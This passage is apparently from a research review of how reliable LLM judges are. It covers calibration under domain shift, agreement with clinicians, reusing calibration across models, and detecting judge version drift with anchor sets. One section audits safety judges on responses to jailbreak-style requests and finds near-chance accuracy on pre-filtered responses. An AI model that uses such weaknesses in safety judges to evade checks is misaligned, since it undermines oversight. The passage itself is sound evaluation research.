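If a judge's scores were right on average before, and its average score stays the same while the share of correct answers falls by 40 points, its scores are now 40 points too high on average. But if its average score falls along with the share of correct answers, the judge may remain perfectly calibrated.

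A judge can also fail completely when the gap is zero. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half the responses score 0.25 and half score 0.75. In the old domain, a quarter of the low-scoring responses and three quarters of the high-scoring ones are correct, so the scores are calibrated. In the new domain, these proportions swap. Half the responses are still correct, so the gap is zero, but every score is off by 0.5 and the ranking is reversed.

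In the experiment, the correlation between the gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. On the second generator's answers it was 0.09. The correlation would have been inflated to 0.44 if the researchers had computed the gap from the same labels they used to score the outcome, which is an easy mistake when labels are scarce.

They also built a formal test that uses the gap to prove that a map has failed. With the 16 labels per domain they had, it never rejected a map. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it detected 13% of the failing maps.

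Computing the accuracy gap also requires labeled answers from the new domain. The same labels can be used to compute the judge's Brier score there directly, and the Brier score was the only predictor of trouble that held up on both generators.

### Transferable calibration

*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a method that needs no new labels. It builds on conformal inference, which turns a score into a range. Conformal inference uses a calibration set to find the distance from the judge's score within which the true label falls in, say, 90% of cases. If that distance is 0.3, a new response scored at 0.6 gets a range from 0.3 to 0.9. Such ranges contain the true label at least 90% of the time, on average, if the new cases come from the same population as the calibration set.

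The usual way to adjust a judge's measured reliability for a new domain is importance weighting. Weighting old cases by how closely their full text resembles the new ones tends to fail. The workshop paper attributes this to an overload of information, since almost any two texts differ in ways unrelated to the judge's mistakes. Its method, RoWCI, reduces each case to a short structured description of whatever explains the judge's errors and matches old and new cases on that description.

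In *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a judge rates each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on five points: whether the judge can verify the answer, whether the reasoning supports the answer, whether the response meets the task's requirements, and two measures of how many of the other responses to the same prompt agree with it. Only 243 combinations of ratings are possible, so a mathematics answer and a history answer can easily receive the same one.

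No method can guarantee a repair from unlabelled cases alone, so this one assumes that every description found in the new domain also occurs in the old one, and that responses with the same description are equally likely to be good in both. The second assumption is a weaker form of the invariance premise. It would fail for a judge that checks arithmetic well and case law badly, because "the judge verified the answer" would then be much weaker evidence of a good response in law.

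According to the workshop paper, the method's coverage was closer to the intended level and more stable than that of rival methods across changes of topic, judged model and response policy. *Range-GRPO* adds indirect evidence from a real change of domain. It fitted the ranges on labelled mathematics problems and used them as rewards on unlabelled questions from other subjects. The trained model averaged 56.6% on three non-mathematical benchmarks, close to the 57.8% of a model trained on fully labelled data. But this was a single training run, and a good final score doesn't establish that the ranges contained the truth as often as they should have.

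### Agreement with human experts

Rules and reference answers are least available in fields such as medicine and law, so a judge's reliability there has to be measured by comparing its judgments with those of experts. The published figures vary widely, even within medicine.

In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians and a panel of three AI judges rated 95 simulated emergency-care conversations. The panel's kappa with each clinician was about 0.95 on whether the model had given in to the patient, as high as the clinicians' kappa with each other. Agreement was lower on whether the model had refused appropriately, and the panel rated the model more generously than either clinician did.

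*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Three judges' kappa with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but the range across individual judge-criterion pairs was 0.34 to 1.00. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found much weaker agreement on 50 responses. GPT-5.5's kappa with the stricter of two independent clinicians was only 0.26, and it passed 17 responses that this clinician had failed. The two clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.47, so a judge could hardly have agreed closely with both.

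| Field and task | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care, giving in to the patient (*SycoEval-EM*) | Each of two clinicians | Kappa 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Emergency care, appropriate refusal (*SycoEval-EM*) | Each of two clinicians | Kappa 0.77 to 0.87 |
| Replies to users with psychosis (*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*) | Human consensus | Kappa 0.56 to 0.75 |
| Medical answers with information missing (*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*) | The stricter clinician | Kappa 0.26 to 0.56 |
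| European human rights cases | Average of three annotators | Correlation 0.16 to 0.33 |

The last row is the legal study described earlier, in which the human annotators barely agreed with one another. Each row has its own judges, rubric and experts, so the table can't isolate the effect of the field. It does suggest that a judge's reliability varies too much within medicine to be reported for the field as a whole. Agreement was highest on a plain question about behaviour and lowest where clinicians had to weigh what a response should have contained. *AI Consilium* (2026) concludes that developers should check a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

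A judge's measured reliability also depends on which experts it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median raw agreement of 0.83 across 13 studies. In one of those studies, a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time agreed with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Of the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human experts to validate the judge and another 21 used four or fewer.

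Fu and Liu (2025) compared the verdicts of five models across 25 languages in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, averaged about 0.3 between languages. This measures consistency, not agreement with people. But a judge whose verdict changes with the language must be wrong in at least one of them, and a check done only in English would miss this inconsistency.

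### What a few new labels can buy

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between old labels and new ones. Its judges compare two responses in both orders and give a verdict only when their uncertainty falls below a cutoff. The researchers set the cutoff on labelled pairs so that at most 10% of the verdicts given would be wrong. They tested four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, using human preferences as the labels.

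A cutoff set on RewardBench, the easiest of the three, let through errors in 15% to 20% of verdicts on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. A cutoff set on either of those was stricter than necessary on RewardBench, where the error rate was 4% to 7%. When a cutoff was moved between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are similarly difficult, the error rate was 8% to 12%. So an old cutoff can work well in a new domain if the two domains are about equally hard for the judge, but the developer usually needs labels from the new domain to know whether they are.

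Badshah and colleagues also tried setting the cutoff with only 50 labelled pairs from the benchmark being judged. The error rate stayed below 8% for every judge on every benchmark. For Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench, 50 local labels gave an error rate of 6.9%, while a cutoff from about 1,000 RewardBench pairs gave 18.9%. However, with the cutoff set on 50 local labels, the judge gave a verdict on only 36% of pairs, compared with 55% when the cutoff was set on 1,000 local labels.

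Together with the 16-label result, this is good evidence that a developer moving to a new domain should label a small number of examples there before refining anything computed from the old one. The samples in these results were large enough to set a single number (a temperature or a cutoff), but much too small to measure sensitivity and specificity well. The medical results also suggest that a judge scoring several criteria needs new labels for each.

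## The same judge on another model's answers

Changing the model that writes the answers can change the judge's task even when the subject, questions and grading standard stay the same. Teams make this change whenever they compare a new model with an old one, or their own model with a competitor's. The new model may write longer answers, sound more certain or make different mistakes. Reusing the error rates measured on the old model's answers seems reasonable because, unlike a move from medicine to law, the switch doesn't change the questions or what counts as a good answer. Reuse also halves the labelling, since only one model's answers need human labels.

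The saving depends on the invariance premise, which here means that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both models' answers.

### How the correction enlarges a mismatch

Suppose a judge has known error rates on an old model's answers and somewhat different ones on a new model's answers. The difference between the judge's acceptance rates for the two models is then:

acceptance gap = J × true gap + mismatch

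J here is the value measured on the old model. The mismatch is the extra share of the new model's answers that the judge accepts only because its error rates have changed. It is the numerator of the earlier formula for the error that comes from reusing old rates. A developer who shares one calibration set applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to both models with the same error rates. The specificity terms cancel in the subtraction, which leaves the acceptance gap divided by J:

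corrected gap = true gap + mismatch / J

Dividing by J undoes the shrinkage of the true gap, but it also enlarges the error from the mismatch. For example, the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 might compare two models that each give good answers half the time. If the new model's bad answers are a little more persuasive, so that specificity on them is 0.6, the judge accepts 60% of the old model's answers and 65% of the new one's. The raw verdicts show a 5-point lead that doesn't exist. Dividing by J = 0.6 increases it to 8.3 points, and dividing by J = 0.2 would increase it to 25.

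The correction still helps when the true gap is large compared with the mismatch. With J at 0.6 and a mismatch of 2 points, a true gap of 20 points appears as 14 in the raw verdicts and 23.3 after correction, so the corrected figure is closer. A true gap of 2 points appears as 3.2 raw and 5.3 corrected, so the raw figure is closer. Developers are most tempted to use shared calibration when comparing successive versions of a model, but it is least safe there because the versions are often only a few points apart.

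### A confident result with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The test compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The set-up imitates a common situation in which the existing model, here Qwen 2.5, already has labels and a challenger, here Gemma 3, has none.

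On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is barely better than chance. Gemma 3 was actually the more accurate model, with 76.6% of its test answers correct against 71.8%. But Mistral Large accepted 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.6% of Qwen 2.5's, so the raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model by 12.7 points. The correction used Qwen 2.5's error rates for both:

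Gemma 3: (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.382 = 0.25

Qwen 2.5: (0.826 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.382 = 0.58

Gemma 3's estimated accuracy was about 50 points too low, and Qwen 2.5 appeared to lead by 33 points. The 95% interval for that lead ran from 19 to 49 points, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that Qwen 2.5 was better.

The table shows all four subjects with Mistral Large as the judge. Each gap is Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points. The last column uses PPI++, the estimator that combines the judge's verdicts with labels from each model's own answers, at the same total labelling cost as shared calibration.

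| Subject | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw verdicts | Shared calibration | Labels from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

Shared calibration was further from the truth than the raw verdicts in every row, and the same was true in all four subjects with the other judge. The raw figure for law was good only by luck, because two large errors cancelled. Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen 2.5's, when only 33% and 31% were correct.

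With labels from both models, the estimated gap in biology had the right sign but was roughly three times the true gap, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7 points) excluded the true value. Because J was so low, PPI++ relied mainly on the labelled questions, which probably happened to favour Gemma 3. The Rogan-Gladen correction with each model's own error rates did no better, giving a gap of −0.2 points with an interval from −64 to +53.

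Most of the biology mismatch came from correct answers. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but 75% of Gemma 3's, and Gemma 4 31B accepted almost the same shares. Specificity was low on both models' answers (0.35 and 0.40), and the difference could have been chance, although Fiedler's discussion stresses the low specificity on Gemma 3's answers.

The answer key may explain part of this. A model can pick the right letter after thin or faulty reasoning, and the key marks that answer correct. A judge told to assess the reasoning may reject it, and that rejection counts as an error. If Gemma 3 was more often right for poor reasons, some of the judge's missing sensitivity on its answers comes from asking the judge about the reasoning but grading it on the final letter. The arithmetic of shared calibration is the same either way, but the J of 0.09 measures agreement with an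 answer key and may not match what human graders would have found.

### Two checks before sharing a calibration set

Fiedler proposes that anyone comparing models with a judge should report J for each model, with a confidence interval, and the difference in J between them. A low J means any correction will be unstable. A difference in J that is clearly not zero means the models can't share a calibration set. Both warning signs appeared in biology, where J on Gemma 3's answers was close to zero and the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

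The checks gave much less warning elsewhere. In mathematics, J was moderate for both models, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet shared calibration gave Qwen 2.5 a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, when the models were practically tied.

Comparing J across models can miss a mismatch even with a large sample, because J adds sensitivity and specificity, and opposite changes in the two can cancel. Suppose the judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 on one model's answers, and 0.8 and 0.8 on another's. J is 0.6 for both, so no number of labels would reveal a difference in J. But the judge is stricter with the second model, and accepts 10 points fewer of its answers than the old error rates imply. Shared calibration therefore underestimates the second model's share of good answers by 10/0.6, or nearly 17 points, whatever that share is.

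Something like this happened in engineering. Mistral Large's specificity was 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5's, a difference too large to put down to chance. Its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma 3's answers, so the difference in J was only −0.10, with an interval that included zero. But shared calibration overstated Gemma 3's lead by almost 20 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have caught this, with no more labels than J already requires.

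### Judges and newer models

Developers usually care about the case where the new model is better than those the judge was validated on. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by sorting nine open models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older models answered 17% to 26% correctly and the newer ones 42% to 50%. The two groups were separated just as clearly on MMLU-Pro.

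The judges were three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, further trained to compare answers. Each training example paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so the judge couldn't succeed by learning which model writes better. The researchers again used the answer key to determine which answers were right. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both presentation orders, so random guessing scores 25%. The table gives the range of changes, in percentage points, across judges and training methods.

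| Comparison | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on older models' answers: accuracy on newer answers minus accuracy on older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Newer answers: judge trained on newer answers minus judge trained on older ones | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Older answers: judge trained on newer answers minus judge trained on older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
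| New answers to unfamiliar questions minus new answers to questions from training | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

Every judge trained on older models' answers did worse on newer ones, and training on newer answers always helped. A judge trained on newer answers judged older answers about as well as a judge trained on them. On the mathematics problems, at least, unfamiliar questions lowered performance more on average than newer answers did. The judge had probably learned something about the solutions to the questions it trained on, which would help it with any model's answers to them.

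Most of the drop seems to come from the newer models' answers being harder to judge, rather than from the judges becoming specialised in the older models' answers. Before any of this training, the same three models were already 2.7 to 4.7 points worse at judging the newer answers on DeepScaleR. Their average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for judges trained on older answers. A judge that is prompted without training therefore seems to face the same problem.

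One possible reason is that better models make more convincing mistakes. Li (2026, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*) looked for this directly by holding the judge fixed while changing the model behind an agent, a program that lets a language model carry out a task in several steps. Li took 35 public submissions of one simple coding agent, each running on a different model or configuration, that had each tried to fix the same 250 real software issues. Three judges (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) saw the issue and the agent's proposed code change, and predicted whether the change would work. Software tests supplied the true outcome.

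The share of failed changes that a judge accepted varied widely with the agent that wrote them, from 7.5% to 95% when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge. Among failed attempts at the same issue, the judges were more likely to accept those from agents that solved more issues overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successful changes, but false acceptance rose faster, so J was lower for stronger agents. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a different coding agent on the same issues. These are associations among public systems, so they don't show that making a given model more capable will raise the judge's error rate. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a judge's specificity will carry over to a stronger model.

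Li also tested whether this would mislead a developer deciding on an upgrade, using 20 pairs of successive versions fixed in advance. Calibrating each judge on the old version and applying the correction to the new one raised the average error in the estimated improvement from 3.8 points to 19.5. The error without the correction was small partly because two distortions offset each other. Judging errors shrank the measured improvements, but the judges also accepted more of the newer versions' failures, which inflated them. The correction removes the shrinkage but multiplies the inflation by 1/J. The judges' median error rates imply a J of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so the multiplier was between about 2.5 and 5.

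The 19.5-point figure is somewhat uncertain. The correction amplifies sampling noise, and in about a quarter of Li's resamples an old version's J was zero or below, which leaves the correction undefined. Tests can also reject a sound fix or pass a bad one, and Li has not yet had people review the code. A second part of the study doesn't rely on tests, because experts labelled 1,106 attempts by four web-browsing agents by hand. There, carrying the calibration from one agent to another raised the average error from 4.3 points to 6.7. Li also simulated judges with the same accuracy but stable error rates, and carrying the calibration over did not look as bad in any simulation as it did in the real data.

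The raw verdicts ranked agents fairly well. On the coding tasks, the judges' ordering of the 35 agents correlated with the true ordering at 0.71 to 0.79. Across the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, no judge confidently called a real improvement a decline. The judges were more often overconfident, declaring eight improvements that the tests could not establish. For example, all three judges put the gain from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 at 10 to 16 points, while the tests gave 4.0 points with an interval that included zero. A developer who only needs a rough ordering of very different models can probably rely on raw verdicts, but a close decision about whether to ship needs labels on both versions.

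A judge sometimes reverses the ranking of two models for reasons that have little to do with capability. In a customer-service benchmark, one of Li's judges reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own scoring ignored.

### A judge that carried over well

A judge doesn't always become less reliable when it grades a different model's answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol graded answers from four frontier models, including itself, on a test of how completely they recalled obscure knowledge. Three graduate annotators independently graded the answers using the same three categories.

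| Model that wrote the answers | Complete recall, human labels | Complete recall, judge | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 44.5% | 45.8% | 92.8% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 36.8% | 38.8% | 92.6% | 0.86 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 40.4% | 41.9% | 90.1% | 0.82 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 35.2% | 36.1% | 93.4% | 0.88 |

The judge scored every model too high, by 0.9 to 2.0 points, but ranked them in the same order as people did. Because the error was similar for all four models, it nearly cancelled out when they were compared. The judge overscored its own answers the most, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

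When a judge makes few errors, its error rates can't differ much between models, and a high J keeps 1/J close to 1. The task probably helped too, since checking what an answer recalled is a narrower job than predicting whether a code change will work. The result supports reusing this judge on similar models and questions, but the researchers had to label answers from all four models to establish that.

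### An audit of safety judges

Safety judges decide whether a model's response to a dangerous request is harmful. Earlier tests had reported high agreement between these judges and people, mostly on ordinary harmful and harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on responses from four open models to requests meant to elicit harmful content, many worded to get past the models' safeguards.

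People rated each response from 1 to 5 for how far the model had complied, and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. On a subset of 2,746 responses, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, the judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Moving the cutoff did not help. On one model's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on how the requests had been written, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement among the judges did not show when they were right either, since they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong on several kinds of request.

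Accuracy also depended on which model had responded. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

The paper gives the number of labelled responses as both 6,442 and 6,642. The correct total is 6,642, because the researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and paid annotators to label 4,272. The paper also swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless responses. The 1,437 harmful responses are 22% of the total, and the 5,205 harmless ones are 78%.

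The larger objection is to how the researchers selected the responses. To save labelling effort, they first ran a separate judge, StrongREJECT, and labelled only the responses it scored as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any competent judge would have marked harmless. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals that a judge classifies correctly 99% of the time, and the other 200 are doubtful ones that it classifies correctly 55% of the time. Its accuracy is 90% on the whole set and 55% on the part that passed the filter. High published agreement and near-chance accuracy could therefore both be correct for the same judge.

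Crayton measured the effect of this kind of choice on a single scorer. Its F1 score was 0.916, the figure given earlier, on responses drawn evenly across models and prompts, but 0.669 on 550 responses chosen to include more of the difficult cases. The scorer looked for unsupported factual claims, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about safety judges, but the result shows that a hard sample alone can make a good scorer look mediocre.

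The audit therefore supports the claim that safety judges are close to guessing on responses another judge has already flagged, but not that they are close to guessing on responses in general. Flagged responses matter because researchers usually count them to measure how often a model can be made to misbehave. StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 responses in this set, and people found 22% of them harmful. That percentage depends on the researchers' mix of models and requests, so it would not apply directly elsewhere. Training a policy against a judge concentrates responses in a similar way, because it favours whatever the judge scores highly.

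## When the judge itself changes

A judge's measured reliability can also go out of date when the judge changes, even if the subject and the models under test stay the same. The company hosting the judge may release a new version under the same name, someone may edit the judge's prompt or rubric, or the developer may switch to another model.

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, and such changes are hard to notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a very short prompt to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each gave to possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities means that the model, or the system running it, has changed. They estimated 2.2 changes a year per model at the host Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. The method can detect even a single step of further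 training, so many of these changes may not affect a judge's verdicts. Retraining is one possible cause, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists others, including compressed weights, a new system prompt and requests sent to misconfigured servers.

Edits to the judge can have much larger effects. In one case in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT scored the same eight saved outputs under three versions of the judging setup. The average score was 0 out of 10 under the first version, 8 under the second and 10 under the third. The first version marked all eight as breaking the required format.

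### Why a falling score is ambiguous

The judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 accepts 60% of a model's responses when half of them are good and 54% when 40% are. A stricter judge, with sensitivity 0.84 and specificity 0.76, also accepts 54% when half are good. A fall from 60% to 54% could therefore mean either that the responses have got worse or that the judge has become stricter. J is 0.6 for both judges, so the stricter one is no worse at telling good responses from bad.

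When scores fall, the developer should fix the model if its responses have got worse and re-measure the judge if it has become stricter. A more lenient judge can hide a real decline. Running the old judge on the new responses would show whether they are worse, but the old version may no longer be available. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through a study of essay marking, when the host restricted it as a legacy model. Developers who run an open model themselves can avoid this by keeping a copy.

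Sunkavalli's study also measured how far scores move between versions. Older and newer judges marked the same 977 Brazilian exam essays out of 1,000.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 to mark essays between two year groups would see scores drop by 133 points even if the writing was equally good. The two versions' scores correlated about equally well with human marks (0.51 and 0.53), so checking only the correlation would have missed the change. Having the old and new judges mark the same 20 essays detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

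### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed group of examples with fixed human labels that the judge scores again and again. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses one to monitor an AI product continuously. A cheap judge scores everything the product writes, and a stronger judge scores a sample. A system alarm goes off when the estimated quality falls too far below its starting level. Separately, after every fifth output, the program picks an anchor at random and has the current strong judge score it. It then computes:

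gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

Scores, labels and the gap all run from 0 to 1, and a gap of 0.5 means exact agreement. If a person gave an anchor 0.50 and the judge gives it 0.70, the gap is 0.60. The baseline is the average gap over the whole anchor set before monitoring begins. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors or their labels, so a lasting move away from the baseline means the judge has changed.

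The human labels cancel out of this comparison on average because they enter the baseline and the later gaps in the same way, which leaves half the average change in the judge's own scores. The test therefore responds equally to a change in the judge whether it moves the judge's scores closer to people's or further away. The labels still show which way the judge has moved relative to people, and they usually make the gaps less noisy than the raw scores.

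### A test that can be checked after every score

The judge's scores vary from anchor to anchor, so the developer needs a test to tell a real change from noise. Li describes the usual practice as running a z-test on the most recent gaps each time a new one arrives, to check whether their average differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain. At the 5% level, one test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but 14 independent tests give at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51% of the time. Tests on overlapping sets of recent gaps aren't independent, so the risk grows more slowly with each test.

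An anytime-valid test is one that people can check after every observation without raising its false-alarm rate. Li's version works like a series of bets. To test whether the judge has become stricter, the program starts with a stake of 1 and bets that each new gap will fall below the baseline:

new stake = old stake × [1 + bet × (baseline − gap)]

The program must choose the size of the bet before it receives the gap. With a baseline of 0.60 and a bet of 1, a gap of 0.50 multiplies the stake by 1.10 and a gap of 0.65 multiplies it by 0.95. After gaps of 0.50, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.40, the stake is 1.10 × 1.10 × 0.95 × 1.20 = 1.38. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm goes off when the stake reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If every gap were 0.50, reaching 20 would take 32 anchor scores.

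If the judge hasn't changed, the gaps average out to the baseline, so the bets neither gain nor lose on average. Someone who stopped as soon as the stake reached 20 would therefore still end up with no more than 1 on average. This means the stake can reach 20 in at most one case in 20, however often anyone checks. *CELEUS* (2026), which uses these tests to evaluate models, gives the general rule that a test with a false-alarm rate of α rejects the null hypothesis once the evidence reaches 1/α. Because the rule allows constant checking, it can also help decide when to run audits during training.

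Li runs one bet in each direction for every scoring criterion. Five criteria make ten bets, so for a total false-alarm rate of 10%, a stake must reach 10/0.1 = 100 before the alarm goes off.

### Blaming the judge or the system

A stricter judge lowers the product's scores as well as the anchors' scores, so the system alarm may go off first. After a system alarm, Li's rule therefore waits for an anchor alarm over a set number of further outputs, called the guard window. If the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm or within the guard window, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the window passes without one, the verdict is that the system got worse. With a window of 300 outputs and a system alarm at output 700, the rule waits until output 1,000.

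A wider window delays flagging the product, but it doesn't raise the limit on how often the rule wrongly flags the judge. The anchor test's false-alarm rate sets that limit. If the judge and the product change together, the rule flags only the judge, because the system alarm depends on a judge the developer can no longer trust. A real decline in the product may go unreported until someone re-measures the judge.

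### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on two sets of human-rated text, HelpSteer2 (assistant responses) and TL;DR (summaries), with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. Li used 200 anchors and ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 outputs for each condition, with any change starting at output 300.

In the first real judge change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro without any signal to the monitor. The new judge was slightly more lenient, and scores on most criteria rose by 0.02 to 0.07. On HelpSteer2, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 outputs. Li's comparison with other tests lists a detection rate of 97%, apparently because it excludes two alarms that went off before the change. On TL;DR, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors, and one scored every 20 outputs, it detected the change in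 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

The method never attributed this change to the product, but the system alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have set it off. For the second change, a harder test, Li kept the same model but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt, which cut helpfulness scores by 0.15 on HelpSteer2. In 60 runs only the judge changed, and in another 60 the product also got worse. The method attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of the 120 runs with a guard window of 300, and in 91 with a window of 50.

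In 53 of those 110 runs, the product had also got worse. Li's rule counts attributing the change to the judge as correct in these runs, but a developer who only re-measured the judge would have missed the product's decline. On TL;DR, the stricter prompt lowered scores by more, which made the change easier to detect, and the method attributed it to the judge in every run. The paper's text reports this as 240 of 240 runs, but its results table covers 120.

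Li also compared three tests on the same HelpSteer2 anchor scores. The Page-Hinkley test is an older method that adds up deviations from an expected average, and Li tuned its threshold on 60 streams that contained no change.

| Test | False alarms when nothing changed | Detected the more lenient judge | Detected the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime-valid test | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| z-test repeated after every score | 75% | 73% | 73% |
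| Tuned Page-Hinkley test | 8% | 8% | 65% |

The repeated z-test raised an alarm in most streams whether or not anything had changed, so its detection rate means little. This also makes it look faster than the anytime-valid test.

The anchor test also has to be fast enough to keep up with the system alarm. Li simulated a much stricter judge, using 50 anchors, scoring one every 20 outputs and setting a guard window of 50 outputs. The method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. The main setup avoided most of these mistakes, but it cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything.

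### What frozen anchors cannot show

An anchor alarm is good evidence that the judge has changed, but the anchor test doesn't measure how the judge treats outputs unlike the anchors. If the product starts to give more persuasive bad answers, and the judge's specificity on them falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the anchor gaps will stay the same. The system alarm probably won't help either, since it relies on the same judge, which now accepts more bad answers.

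Li's test can also miss a change in the judge's errors on the anchors, because it tracks only the average gap. Suppose half the anchors are good and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while its specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The judge still accepts 60% of the anchors, so the average gap doesn't move, but J falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Comparing the two rates separately would again detect the change, although that takes more anchor scores.

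*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested how well anchors predict a judge's behaviour on other items of the same kind. Older and newer versions of several judges scored machine-learning research proposals. The anchor set had 48 proposals, half chosen for being clearly clean or flawed, and the pool had 220 others (300 for Mistral). The table gives the shift in standard deviations of the scores, which is positive if the newer judge was stricter. The last column gives the share of the pool's top 30% that changed with the judge.

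| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on the larger pool | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +0.45 | +0.73 | 27% |

The anchors predicted the Qwen shift well, overestimated the Gemma shift and underestimated the GPT shift. With a pass mark of 6, the two GPT versions gave different pass/fail results on 12.5% of the anchors but 33% of the pool. Part of the turnover in the last column is random, since 18% of GPT-5.5's top 30% changed when it scored the pool a second time.

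Gemma's average shift hid changes in opposite directions. On the pool, the newer version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. The average shift was close to zero, and its interval included zero. But the newer version was much better at telling clean anchors from flawed ones, so it was probably an improvement despite the small average shift.

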